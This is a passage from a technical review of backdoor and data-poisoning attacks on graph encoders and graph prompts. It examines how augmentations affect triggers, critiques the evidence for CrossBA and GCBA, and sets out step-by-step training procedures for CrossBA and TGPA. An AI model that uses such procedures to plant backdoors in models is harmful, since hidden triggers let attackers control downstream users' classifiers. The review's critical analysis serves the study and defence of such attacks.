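- in both views with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$;
- in only one view with probability $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$.

The table gives these probabilities for three pairs of deletion rates.

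| Deletion rates | In neither view | In both views | In only one view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Heavy edge deletion makes the trigger rarer in training but cannot keep it out, because the trainer draws new views in every pass over the graph. In 200 passes at deletion rates of 0.2 and 0.4, each trigger edge would be in exactly one of the two views about 88 times. With both rates at 0.8, about as much deletion as GRACE tolerates, the edge would still be in exactly one view about 64 times, but in both only about eight times.

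When neither view contains the edge, the victim gets clean training. When both do, the loss aligns two triggered copies of the same target-class node, much as in the clean-label attack that did poorly on images. When only one does, the loss pulls the node's triggered embedding towards its clean embedding. Zhang and colleagues consider this last case the most important because it resembles the attacker's goal. They add that their argument concerns only positive pairs, so it also covers CCA-SSG.

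This argument has a gap. The attacker wants *any* node with the trigger to resemble the target class, but the loss compares a target-class node only with itself. An encoder that ignored the trigger would satisfy the loss equally well.

For example, suppose clean target-class nodes have the embedding (1, 0) and nodes of another class have (0, 1). The trigger has no effect on encoder A's embeddings, while encoder B adds (3, 0) to the embedding of any node that carries it. A triggered target-class node therefore has the embedding (1, 0) with encoder A and (4, 0) with encoder B. Both point in the same direction as the clean embedding, so the cosine similarity between the clean and triggered versions is 1 with either encoder. A triggered node of the other class stays at (0, 1) with encoder A but moves to (3, 1) with encoder B, where its similarity to the target class is 0.95, so only encoder B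 has a backdoor. The positive pairs cannot distinguish the two encoders because the attacker attached triggers only to target-class nodes.

The rest of the augmentation may favour encoder B. Suppose it removes so much of a target-class node's own information that the node's embedding would be (1, 1) without the trigger. Encoder A's similarity to the clean embedding is then only 0.71, while encoder B produces (4, 1), with a similarity of 0.97, because the trigger supplies the missing class information. Augmentations could therefore encourage a backdoor by making everything except the trigger less reliable. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why an encoder learns to use the trigger instead of ignoring it.

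Deleting a victim's other edges also gives a surviving trigger more weight. If the victim in the earlier example lost its edges to two of its four other neighbours, the trigger's share of the victim's new value would rise from one sixth to one quarter.

### What feature masking does to the trigger

Edge deletion removes either the whole trigger or none of it, while feature masking always removes part of it. Zhu and colleagues mask the same features for every node in a view, so the victim node loses the same features as the trigger. Masking therefore does not systematically reduce the trigger's share of the victim's embedding.

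If a trigger node contains 400 words and the masking rates are 0.2 and 0.4, one view retains 320 words on average and the other 240, with 192 in common. If both rates were 0.8, each view would retain about 80 words and the two would share only about 16, which could still be a recognisable pattern. At these rates, a trigger of 14 words would keep about three words in each view, usually with none or one in common. GCBA's large attack budget therefore helps protect its poisoning trigger against masking, though it also makes the trigger conspicuous.

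Masking might even make the trigger more robust. Each pass hides a different part of the trigger, so the encoder may learn to respond to many of its words instead of relying on a few. Zhang and colleagues' ablation, an experiment that changes one component at a time, changed only how the trigger's edges were treated, so it doesn't test this.

### Controlling the trigger's edge

For the ablation, Zhang and colleagues modified the augmentations to produce each case separately and trained an encoder for each. The results for the ordinary attack match those for GRACE on Cora, except that the flipping rate differs by 0.2 points.

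| Treatment of the trigger | Attack success rate (%) | Flipping rate (%) | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger nodes in the graph | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Edge always kept in both views | 100 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Edge kept in one view and deleted from the other | 81.2 | 78.0 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary random deletion | 96.2 | 95.7 | 0.2 |

The condition without trigger nodes differs slightly from the case it represents, in which the trainer deletes a trigger's edge from both views. The isolated trigger node then stays in the graph and still enters the loss. This probably matters little, because an isolated trigger has no connection to the target class.

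The one-view result supports part of Zhang and colleagues' argument. The trigger never appeared in both views of a victim, yet the encoder learned a backdoor with a flipping rate of 78%, so deleting the edge from one view does not prevent the attack.

Keeping the edge in both views worked even better, which is not what one would expect from Zhang and colleagues' reasoning. They had likened this case to the weak clean-label attack on images, arguing that merely placing a trigger beside target-class content does not create a strong link, but in their own test it created the strongest link possible. They reply that the one-view case is still critical, because a trainer's random deletions will produce every case and the attacker cannot control them. That is true, but it only explains why the attack survives deletion, not why deletion would help it. In this test, ordinary deletion lowered the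 success rate by 3.8 points compared with never deleting the trigger's edge.

Results with GCA give a rough check on the effect of more frequent edge deletion. A trigger node with a single neighbour is not central to the graph, so GCA probably treats its edge as unimportant and deletes it more often than most. Poisoning still worked better with GCA than with GRACE on the three citation networks. On the two social networks, GCA reduced the attack's success from 100% to 90.6% on BlogCatalog and from 97.4% to 93.9% on Flickr. The effect is therefore inconsistent across datasets. GCA also changes the feature masking, so these results do not isolate the effect of edge deletion. A better test would vary only the deletion rate.

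### Earlier evidence from images

Research on image encoders may explain why a trigger in both views can work so well. Li, Pang and colleagues introduced CTRL, a poisoning attack whose trigger is a faint periodic pattern across the whole image, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*. The attacker adds the pattern to target-class images that make up at most 1% of the training data, without knowing the encoder or the training method. Cropping an image or changing its colours leaves much of the pattern intact.

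Li and colleagues assume that the embedding of a triggered image is a mixture of the embeddings of the clean image $x$ and the trigger $r$:

$$f(x \oplus r) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's weight. The similarity between two triggered views is then

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\big]$$

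with a plus sign marking the other view. The term in square brackets compares the trigger with target-class content. Training raises the total similarity, and one way to do so is to make these two embeddings more alike.

The same algebra fits the graph ablation. With one layer of plain averaging, a victim's new value is a mixture of its own value and its neighbours' values. If the victim has four neighbours besides the trigger, the trigger's weight $\alpha$ is one sixth. When the edge between trigger and victim is in both views, the comparisons between trigger and class have a combined weight of $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, or about 0.28. When the edge is in only one view, the single comparison has weight $\alpha$, or about 0.17. This would make the trigger easier to learn when it appears in both views, as Zhang and colleagues found. The calculation is only suggestive, because real encoders have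 nonlinear layers and the loss normalises the embeddings.

Li and colleagues speculate that the vulnerability comes from representation invariance, which means that contrastive training gives different views of an input similar embeddings. Invariance helps an encoder withstand small alterations, but it also entangles the trigger with the target class. To measure this entanglement, they counted how many of each triggered image's 100 nearest neighbours in the embedding space came from the target class. As they made the trigger stronger, this share rose to 100% and then fell to zero, because a very strong trigger dominated the embedding and pulled the image away from every class. The attack success rate also rose and then fell, whereas in a supervised attack it rose to about 100% and stayed there. This is good evidence that entanglement matters, but it supports their explanation only indirectly,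 because they varied the trigger's strength and not the augmentations.

Li and colleagues' comparison of triggers shows that augmentations can weaken a fragile one. They used SimCLR, a contrastive method for images, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. CTRL succeeded 85.3% of the time. A small patch succeeded 33.2% of the time in a random position and 10.5% of the time, close to chance, when fixed in the lower-right corner. They attribute the patch's poor results to augmentations that distort it or cut it off.

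Attackers have since designed triggers to survive augmentation. *FIDA* (2026) describes an earlier attack that does this by separating the trigger from the effects of standard augmentations. In *DSBA* (2026), the attacker supplies the pretrained image encoder and has three objectives, one of which is robustness to cropping and colour changes.

Another image attack, CorruptEncoder, benefits from cropping (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*). The attacker pastes an object from the target class and a trigger into different parts of a background image. When one random crop contains the object and the other contains the trigger, the loss pulls their embeddings together. The attacker needs only three images of the target class, and in the main experiments poisoned 0.5% of the pretraining data.

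Zhang, Liu and colleagues also proposed a defence called localized cropping. The trainer takes one random crop, enlarges its area slightly, and takes the second crop from within the enlarged area. The two crops are then so close together that one is unlikely to contain only the object while the other contains only the trigger. The table shows results on a downstream task with 100 classes of images.

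| Pretraining augmentations | Clean accuracy without an attack (%) | Clean accuracy with the backdoor (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.8 | 61.2 | 89.9 |
| Random cropping only | 44.2 | 44.7 | 69.3 |
| All except random cropping | 32.4 | 31.1 | 2.0 |
| Localized cropping in place of random cropping | 56.2 | 56.3 | 0.9 |

This attack plants the backdoor through cropping, the same augmentation that makes the encoder useful. Localized cropping almost eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on an unattacked encoder. Removing cropping altogether also stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by 28.4 points.

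### Why cropping has no exact counterpart in graphs

An image crop can separate a trigger from the object it accompanies. In CorruptEncoder's most useful pair of crops, one contains the trigger without the object, so the encoder must use the trigger or the background to match the other crop. Edge deletion cannot separate a trigger from a node in this way, because a node's embedding always includes the node itself. A triggered view of a target-class node therefore still contains some target-class information, unless masking removes it, and the encoder can match the two views using that information instead of the trigger.

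The nearest counterpart is subgraph sampling, one of GraphCL's augmentations for whole graphs. One sample could contain the trigger and the other the part that determines the graph's class. But a graph has no fixed grid on which an attacker could calculate the best positions, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues did for the object and the trigger.

Localized cropping would not translate well to graphs either. The obvious graph version would delete the same edges from both views, so a trigger's edge would appear in both or neither. GCBA succeeded 100% of the time when the edge was always in both. Copying the image defence in this way could therefore prevent the weaker kind of backdoor attack, which relies on the edge being in only one view, while still allowing the stronger kind.

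### Newer tests on graphs

More recent graph experiments suggest that a backdoor can work without the one-view case. Sui and colleagues tested attacks on encoders pretrained with DGI, which in its usual form does not compare two views with different edges deleted. They gave the attacker control of data processing and training, and poisoned 5% of the training data. On Cora, GRBA succeeded 72.3% of the time, and three clean-label attacks adapted from supervised learning succeeded between 59.7% and 78.3% of the time. They don't report flipping rates, so some of these successes may be ordinary errors, but the highest rates are hard to explain that way.

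*Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* reports a test in which contrastive training appears to weaken an attack. On PubMed, a citation network, the paper tested triggers built for a supervised GCN against models trained in other ways. Triggers from GTA, an attack that tailors the trigger to each victim, succeeded 88.8% of the time on the GCN but only 31.5% with GRACE, a contrastive method.

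Augmentation is only one possible reason for that fall. GRACE also has a different loss, and only its task head is trained on the labels that the attacker changed. Its clean accuracy in this test was 62.2%, compared with 85.1% for the GCN, so the encoder was worse at the task in general. The same triggers succeeded only 21.3% of the time with GraphPrompt, which suggests that they were closely fitted to supervised training and would have done poorly after many kinds of change to it.

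### Spread through message passing

After pretraining, a trigger can also spread through the graph independently of augmentation. Message passing carries the trigger's features beyond the victim node to its neighbours, without changing the encoder's parameters.

In the earlier graph A–B–C, with a trigger node of value 12 attached to C, a second layer of averaging gives values of 2.5 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. Without the trigger, they would be 2.5, about 1.67 and 1. The trigger raises C's value by 3 and B's by about 1.33, even though B has no edge to the trigger. A is unchanged because it is three steps from the trigger, so the effect would take a third layer to reach it.

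Zhang and colleagues attacked one victim at a time to keep a trigger from affecting the results for neighbouring victims, so their success rates do not measure this kind of spread. Sui and colleagues measured it for GRBA by calculating the attack success rate at distances of one, two and three hops (steps along edges). The last column below gives the share of nodes that a classifier would put in the target class if it divided nodes equally among the classes.

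| Dataset | One hop (%) | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) | Equal share per class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 72.3 | 35.6 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| CiteSeer | 83.4 | 36.5 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| PubMed | 78.0 | 25.8 | 17.5 | 33.3 |
| Flickr | 38.9 | 16.4 | 9.1 | 14.3 |

The one-hop rates are identical to the success rates in Sui and colleagues' main results, so distance is probably measured from the trigger, with the victim one hop away and the victim's neighbours two. If so, the two-hop rate on Cora means that about a third of the neighbours were also classified into the target class.

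The trigger didn't necessarily move these nodes into the target class. Sui and colleagues don't report rates for a clean encoder, which would have put some of them there anyway. How many depends on which nodes they counted. If they included nodes that really belong to the target class, the 22.1% rate at three hops on Cora could be mostly correct classification. If they excluded those nodes, a clean encoder's rate would be much lower. An encoder with 83% accuracy whose errors fell equally on the other six classes would put only about 3% of nodes in the target class by mistake.

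They may have left out nodes that really belong to the target class. After purification, the three-hop rate on Cora was 0%, although the encoder still classified about 82% of nodes correctly and would have recognised many real target-class nodes. This makes it more likely that the backdoor did spread to some extent. But the three-hop rate on Flickr was also 0% after purification, even though that encoder misclassified about half of all nodes. Ordinary errors alone should have put some nodes in the target class, so the purified encoder is a doubtful substitute for a clean one.

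A two-layer encoder carries a trigger's features at most two hops, so any three-hop rate measured on it would count only classifications that occur without the trigger.

There is clearer evidence that the trigger acts through particular edges. Sui and colleagues used GNNExplainer, a tool that estimates how much each edge contributes to a prediction, and removed the edges with the highest scores. GRBA's one-hop success rate on Cora fell from 72.3% to 8.1%, but only to 69.3% when they removed the same number of edges at random. Exposing a trigger in a trained model by random deletion requires removing many more edges. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) deletes edges at a rate of 0.5, repeats this ten times, and uses the variation in the predictions to distinguish poisoned nodes from clean ones.

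## Can the backdoor work when the attacker does not know the downstream task?

An attacker who publishes an encoder for general use can't collect the target-class examples that GCBA needs, because the classes depend on each user's downstream task. CrossBA, an attack by Lyu and colleagues, relies on control of pretraining instead.

CrossBA treats every input as a whole graph. To classify a single node, the user extracts the subgraph around it and classifies that, so one attack covers both node and graph classification. The attacker connects one of the three trigger nodes to an anchor node in the victim graph.

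### The trigger as its own target

The attacker has no labelled examples but still needs a target embedding. CrossBA uses the embedding of the trigger graph, which is the vector the encoder produces when given only the three trigger nodes. The attacker trains the encoder to produce nearly the same vector for any graph with the trigger attached. Lyu and colleagues call this a collision.

A task head gives the same output for any two graphs with identical embeddings. If the encoder maps every triggered graph to the same embedding as the trigger, any head will give them all the same label, so the attacker doesn't need to know the downstream labels.

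The attacker could also choose an arbitrary vector as the target. Lyu and colleagues argue against this because such a vector might lie far from the embeddings of real graphs, where an anomaly detector would flag it. The trigger's embedding is at least one the encoder produces for some graph.

### The four losses

The attacker minimises a sum of four losses over the encoder's parameters and the trigger's features:

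$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bdk}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{clr}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{sim}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}^{a}_{\text{sim}}$$

The backdoor loss creates the collision. If $E$ is the backdoored encoder, $\Delta$ the trigger graph and $G$ a clean pretraining graph, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bdk}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\mathrm{sim}\big(E(G \oplus \Delta),\ E(\Delta)\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\mathrm{sim}\big(E(G \oplus \Delta),\ E(G)\big)\big]$$

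The first part pulls triggered graphs towards the trigger's embedding, and the second pushes each one away from its own clean embedding. The other three losses are

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clr}}$, an ordinary contrastive loss on clean graphs, with views made by adding or removing edges at random;
- $\mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{sim}}$, the embedding alignment loss, which keeps the embeddings of clean graphs close to those of a clean reference encoder, as GCBA's clean loss does;
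- $\mathcal{L}^{a}_{\text{sim}}$, the feature affinity loss, which makes the trigger nodes' features resemble those of the anchor.

On most datasets, Lyu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and both $\lambda$ and $\beta$ to 0.05, so the push away from the clean embedding is weak. Suppose a triggered graph's similarity to the trigger rises from 0.3 to 0.95, while its similarity to its clean version falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The backdoor loss then falls by 0.685, from −0.255 to −0.94, and the collision accounts for 0.65 of that.

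The trigger has the same features wherever the attacker attaches it, so the affinity loss can only make it resemble a typical anchor. A trigger that looks ordinary among the pretraining graphs may still look odd in a user's data.

### Tuning the trigger and the encoder in turn

The attacker doesn't minimise the four losses all at once. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a clean encoder with the contrastive loss, and make a copy to be backdoored.
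2. Attach the current trigger to a randomly chosen node in each pretraining graph.
3. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust the trigger's features to lower the backdoor loss and the affinity loss.
4. Hold the trigger fixed and adjust the encoder, so that triggered graphs move closer to the trigger's embedding while clean graphs stay close to their original embeddings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

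The update that Lyu and colleagues give for step 4 contains neither the contrastive loss nor the push away from clean embeddings. If their code follows this update, contrastive training affects the backdoored encoder only through the clean encoder it was copied from. The procedure is then close to GCBA's crafting attack, except that the target moves. Each change to the trigger's features in step 3 also changes the trigger's embedding, so the attacker can move the target to where the encoder can easily reach it.

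Lyu and colleagues avoid the problem of binary features by compressing every node's features to 100 numbers with singular value decomposition, a standard way to summarise a large table. Gradient descent can adjust these numbers freely. But in a real citation network, an attacker would have to write three papers whose words compress to the right numbers, and the experiments don't test whether that is possible.

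### Five kinds of mismatch

The user's data may differ from the pretraining data in several ways. Lyu and colleagues tested five:

- **Distribution:** the data have the same source, features and classes but are distributed differently.
- **Class:** the data have the same source, but the user's classes are not the ones in the pretraining data.
- **Dataset:** the user has a different dataset of the same kind. For example, the attacker pretrains on Cora and the user classifies papers in CiteSeer.
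- **Domain:** the user has a different kind of data. The attacker pretrains on Amazon-Photo, a network of products that people buy together, and the user classifies papers.
- **Task:** the attacker pretrains on graphs from a graph-classification dataset, such as the enzymes in ENZYMES, and the user classifies nodes.

They used two kinds of encoder, a graph attention network and a graph transformer, and three prompting methods: ProG and GraphPrompt (both described earlier) and ProG-Meta. ProG-Meta adds meta-learning to ProG, training on many small tasks so that the prompt adapts quickly to a new one. The table gives CrossBA's lowest and highest attack success rates across datasets and encoders.

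| Mismatch | ProG (%) | ProG-Meta (%) | GraphPrompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 90–100 | 100 | 99–100 |
| Class | 100 | 100 | 94–100 |
| Dataset | 97–100 | 100 | 93–100 |
| Domain | 100 | 100 | 99–100 |
| Task | 87–100 | 87–100 | 97–100 |

The success rate was at least 97% in 124 of the 132 cases. Lyu and colleagues don't report flipping rates, but with six or seven classes of similar size, only about 15% of inputs would already belong to the target class, too few to explain these results. The ProG-Meta results are less impressive because those tasks seem to have had only two classes. Encoders that had stopped working scored about 50% on most of them, the score expected from guessing between two classes.

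The backdoored encoders' accuracy on clean inputs was never more than six percentage points below that of clean encoders, and was sometimes much higher. In the task test on CiteSeer with ProG-Meta and a graph attention network, the backdoored encoder scored 90% and the clean one scored 64%. A backdoor is unlikely to improve an encoder by 26 points, so some of the clean encoders were probably poorly trained, or accuracy varied a lot between runs. Either way, a small accuracy drop in these tables is weak evidence that a user would notice nothing wrong.

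Lyu and colleagues also pretrained each encoder in the way its prompting method normally requires, using GraphCL for the two versions of ProG and link prediction for GraphPrompt. Link prediction trains an encoder to tell which nodes share an edge. The results therefore show that CrossBA works with both families of prompt, but not that a single published encoder would work with both. An attacker who knows nothing about the prompting method would need such an encoder.

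### Is the comparison with GCBA fair?

Lyu and colleagues adapted GCBA for an attacker who has no examples of the target class. The attacker clusters the clean pretraining embeddings and uses the centre of one cluster as the target embedding. GCBA_R picks the cluster at random, while GCBA_M picks the one whose centre is farthest from the others. The attacker then retrains the encoder as in GCBA's crafting attack.

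The table shows the results on CiteSeer with ProG and a graph attention network, when only the distribution differs.

| Attack | Accuracy on clean inputs (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | – |
| CrossBA | 83 | 90 |
| GCBA_R | 24 | 51 |
| GCBA_M | 24 | 62 |

An accuracy of 24% on six classes is barely better than guessing. The adapted GCBA ruined this encoder, so its attack success rate means little. In the domain test on Cora, GCBA_R had an attack success rate of 100% with an accuracy of 18%, which a classification head could produce by putting nearly everything in one class.

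Some of this damage may come from the learning rate. Lyu and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for GCBA and 0.0001 for CrossBA, so GCBA changed the encoder in steps about ten times as large. They took GCBA's rate from its original experiments, which used other pretraining methods. In those experiments, crafting lowered accuracy on Cora by at most about ten points. A fair comparison would tune the rate for each attack.

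Other results suggest that CrossBA would still outperform GCBA. With GraphPrompt on the same dataset and encoder, the two GCBA variants kept accuracies of 69% and 78%, close to the clean encoder's 76%, so a collapse in accuracy can't explain why their attacks succeeded only 5% and 1% of the time. CrossBA's attack succeeded every time.

*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* independently compares GCBA and CrossBA as baselines for GFM-BA. It tested them on graph foundation models pretrained on several datasets, with users who had five labelled examples per class. GCBA's clean accuracy was within nine points of CrossBA's except on CiteSeer with a model called SAMGPT, where the gap reached 15 points. CrossBA succeeded more often in every comparison. On Cora with a model called GCOPE, it succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 27% for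 GCBA_R and 33% for GCBA_M. The difference was much smaller on PubMed with SAMGPT, where CrossBA succeeded 100% of the time, GCBA_R 89% and GCBA_M 95%.

### Results on other foundation models

The same experiments cast doubt on CrossBA's stealth. GFM-BA leaves the encoder unchanged, so its accuracy is a reasonable estimate of a clean encoder's. CrossBA's accuracy was less than five points lower than GFM-BA's with GCOPE and SAMGPT, but 11 to 23 points lower with a third model, MDGPT. On CiteSeer, for instance, MDGPT scored 38% with CrossBA and 61% with GFM-BA. A user who knew roughly what accuracy to expect would probably reject the CrossBA encoder. CrossBA's attack success rates, 74% to 100% across the three models, were also lower than in the original experiments, though still far above chance.

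CrossBA did much worse on models that combine graphs with language. In *Trojaning the Alignment*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) adapted it to three foundation models trained to match each node's graph embedding to an embedding of its text. On Cora and OGB-arxiv, a larger citation network, CrossBA succeeded only 25.8% to 42.7% of the time. It also lowered GraphCLIP's clean accuracy on Cora from 67.3% to 13.8% and G2P2's from 62.5% to 16.9%.

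They suggest that the clean text holds a node's graph embedding in place, so a trigger that affects only the graph cannot move it into another class. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why accuracy on clean nodes collapsed. That looks more like a poor fit between the attack and the models. Their threat model also assumes that the victim trains the graph encoder privately. If they tested CrossBA under that assumption, the attacker lacked the control over pretraining that CrossBA needs. The result is better evidence that CrossBA needs redesigning for these models than that the models resist backdoors. Lyu and colleagues had themselves left graphs with text to future work.

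### Choosing a vector instead of a label

The CrossBA attacker chooses where triggered graphs land in the embedding space, but the user's task head determines which class that location is assigned to. For example, suppose every triggered graph has the embedding (2, 1), and a linear head scores each class by taking the dot product of the embedding and that class's weights.

In this example, the encoder gives every triggered paper the embedding (2, 1). One user sorts papers by topic, using a head with weights (1, 0) for physics and (0, 1) for security. The scores are 2 and 1, so every triggered paper is classified as physics. A second user sorts papers by country with the same encoder, using a head with weights (0.6, 0) for France and (0.2, 1) for Japan. The scores are 1.2 and 1.4, so every triggered paper is assigned to Japan. The backdoor works in both cases, although the attacker chose neither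 label.

This matters when only one label is useful to the attacker. A borrower who wants a high credit rating gains nothing from a trigger that always leads to a low one, though they could attach it to a rival. An attacker who only wants a fraud detector to make mistakes has the same problem, because the trigger will expose fraudulent accounts instead of hiding them if the target embedding falls in the "fraud" class.

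The target class may also vary between users. The backdoor loss pushes triggered graphs away from clean ones, and the user trains the head only on clean examples. If the target embedding lies far from those of all the clean examples, its class depends on how the head extrapolates, so two users with the same classes but different labelled examples might get different target classes. Lyu and colleagues' success rates would not show this, because they define the target class as whichever class the head assigns to the target embedding. An attack can therefore score 100% each time even if the class changes between users.

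*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* reports separate success rates for an attacker who must name the class in advance. For CrossBA, these range from 8% to 33%. Each is the ordinary success rate divided by the number of classes. On Cora, for example, 100% divided by seven classes gives 14.3%. This is the chance that a class named at random is the right one, so the figures add no experimental evidence. They do correctly describe the attacker's chances before the encoder is in use. Afterwards, the attacker can attach the trigger once, see which class is predicted, and decide whether the trigger is worth using.

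### Do prompts help the backdoor to transfer?

Lyu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the attack survives such large changes in data. They claim that a prompt, by adapting the encoder to a new task, also helps the backdoor to transfer. Their argument rests on an upper bound for the backdoor loss on the user's data, which can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}^{t}_{\text{bdk}} \le \mathcal{L}^{s}_{\text{clr}} + 2\sqrt{B - S_1} + 2\sqrt{B - S_2} + C_1, \qquad B = 2\sqrt{k}\,(k-1)\,L\mu$$

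where

- $\mathcal{L}^{t}_{\text{bdk}}$ is the backdoor loss on the user's data and $\mathcal{L}^{s}_{\text{clr}}$ the contrastive loss in pretraining;
- $k$ is the number of nodes in a graph;
- $L$ is the encoder's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its output can change when its input changes;
- $\mu$ is an upper limit on the size of the matrix of node features;
- $S_1$ is the average similarity between altered copies of the trigger graph and triggered pretraining graphs;
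- $S_2$ is the average similarity between triggered pretraining graphs and the user's triggered graphs with the prompt attached;
- $C_1$ is a constant.

The claim is that a prompt makes the user's graphs resemble the pretraining graphs. This raises $S_2$, which lowers the bound and so favours the backdoor. Tuning the trigger is supposed to lower the bound too, by raising $S_1$.

The prompt can change the bound only slightly, which undermines this argument. Suppose the graphs have 100 nodes, $L\mu$ is 1, and similarities lie between 0 and 1. Then $B$ is $2 \times 10 \times 99 = 1980$. The term containing $S_2$ is $2\sqrt{1980}$, or about 88.99, if the prompt achieves no similarity, and $2\sqrt{1979}$, or about 88.97, if it achieves perfect similarity. The best possible prompt therefore lowers the bound by about 0.02.

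The backdoor loss is a combination of cosine similarities, and with $\lambda = 0.05$ it cannot exceed 1.05. The two square roots together only limit it to about 178, so the inequality holds whether the backdoor transfers perfectly or not at all. Smaller graphs don't help much, since with ten nodes the $S_2$ term is about 15 and the best prompt lowers it by about 0.13. Using 1 for $L\mu$ doesn't exaggerate the problem either. If each of the 100 nodes had a feature vector of length 1, $\mu$ would be 10.

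The large numbers come from the proof in the appendix. Lyu and colleagues start from a known result on transferring a classifier between two datasets. It uses a distance that adds the average similarity within each dataset and subtracts the average similarity between them. The classifier in their proof uses a similarity function that never exceeds 1. If the distance uses a similarity function with the same limit, the two within-dataset averages add up to at most 2. But the proof replaces each of these averages with the general limit $\sqrt{k}(k-1)L\mu$, which is 990 in this example, too large for any realistic change in similarity to matter.

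Keeping the original averages would give a more useful bound. The standard distance subtracts the similarity between datasets twice, so that two identical datasets have a distance of zero, whereas Lyu and colleagues subtract it once. Suppose both within-dataset averages are 0.9 and a prompt raises the similarity between datasets from 0.3 to 0.8. The standard distance then falls from 1.2 to 0.2, and the corresponding term in the bound falls from about 2.19 to 0.89. A prompt could therefore noticeably reduce the upper limit on the loss, but this would not prove that the loss itself falls.

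There is also a gap between the theorem and what users do. Lyu and colleagues' first proposition is that some prompt maximises the similarity between clean pretraining graphs and the user's clean graphs, but the term $S_2$ concerns triggered graphs. Users also train the prompt to classify labelled examples correctly, which may or may not make those examples resemble the pretraining data.

The experiments don't fill this gap. They show that the backdoor works with three kinds of prompt, but Lyu and colleagues describe no comparison without a prompt. Changing the number of prompt tokens in ProG had little effect, and the success rate stayed above 90%. With rates this high, any benefit from the prompt would be hard to see. The evidence on tuning the trigger is also indirect, because the experiment that omits tuning also applies a defence that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. The fall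 in success could mean that an untuned trigger transfers badly or that the defence removes it more easily.

The collision itself offers a simpler explanation, at least for GraphPrompt. GraphPrompt's vector $p$ is the same for every node, so if the readout is a sum or an average, multiplying before pooling gives the same result as multiplying afterwards:

$$\sum_{v} p \odot h_v = p \odot \sum_{v} h_v$$

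If two triggered graphs both have the embedding (4, 2), a prompt of (1, 0.1) turns both into (4, 0.2). No choice of $p$ can separate them, so if the collision is exact, the user's head must give them the same label. In practice the collision is only approximate, and a prompt could magnify the remaining differences. This guarantee does not extend to ProG, because its prompt nodes enter the graph before the encoder runs and could change how the encoder responds to the trigger. The attack's high success rates with ProG are therefore an experimental finding.

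## How can a graph prompt carry a backdoor while the encoder stays frozen?

CrossBA hides its backdoor in the encoder, and the user trains the prompt on clean data. An attacker who supplies the prompt instead of the encoder cannot change the encoder, so the whole backdoor must fit into the prompt, the trigger and perhaps a task head.

### Why a frozen encoder makes the attack harder

The attacker has very few parameters to train. Lin and colleagues designed their attack, TGPA, for this situation and tested it mainly on a two-layer GCN with 128 units per layer. On Cora, such an encoder has about 200,000 parameters, while a GraphPrompt prompt has only 128. The prompt has to keep the classifier accurate on clean nodes and also make the trigger work.

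GraphPrompt's task head has no weights. It sums the prompted embeddings of the labelled nodes in each class to get a class centre, and assigns a new node to the class with the most similar centre. An attacker can still tamper with this head by including triggered nodes in the target class's sum, but this shifts the centre for clean nodes too.

For example, suppose the target class is centred at (1, 0, 0.5) and another class at (0, 1, 0). The trigger moves a node of the other class from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0.4). The node's cosine similarity is 0.93 to its own class's centre and 0.17 to the target's, so the trigger fails. If the attacker adds 500 triggered nodes to the 100 clean ones in the target class's sum, the target centre shifts to the direction (0.2, 1, 0.5). The triggered node's similarity to the target centre is then 0.98, so the trigger works. But the similarity of the other class's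 clean nodes to the target centre also rises, from 0 to 0.88, and ordinary variation could push some of them into the target class.

If a prompt multiplies the third dimension by 5, the original target centre becomes (1, 0, 2.5) and the triggered node becomes (0, 1, 2). The triggered node's similarity is then 0.83 to the target and 0.45 to its own class, while clean nodes of that class stay at (0, 1, 0). The prompt magnifies a small change that the frozen encoder already makes, so the attacker also needs a trigger that produces a suitable change.

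Lin and colleagues tested whether they could plant a backdoor by tampering with only the task head. They trained a clean prompt, then updated only the head on data poisoned using three attacks on supervised graph networks. SBA attaches a fixed random subgraph as the trigger, GTA tailors the trigger to each victim, and UGBA also makes the trigger resemble the victim. With GraphPrompt on Cora and PubMed, none of the attacks succeeded more than 31.4% of the time.

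### How TGPA trains the prompt and the trigger

In TGPA, the attacker poses as a service that prepares prompts and task heads for customers. A small neural network, the trigger generator, reads the victim's prompted embedding and produces the features and edges of seven new nodes, which form the trigger. Lin and colleagues round the edge values to 0 or 1 but don't describe rounding the features, so an attacker on Cora, where each node is a paper, might be unable to write papers that match them.

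Training all the parts at once tends to improve either the backdoor or clean accuracy at the expense of the other, so the attacker proceeds in stages:

1. Train a clean prompt and task head on the labelled nodes.
2. Attach triggers to some randomly chosen unlabelled nodes and give them the target label.
3. Find the small change to the prompt that would do the backdoor the most harm.
4. Adjust the prompt and head so that clean nodes get their correct labels, and triggered nodes get the target label even after that change.
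5. Hold the prompt and head fixed, and adjust the trigger generator to send more nodes to the target class.
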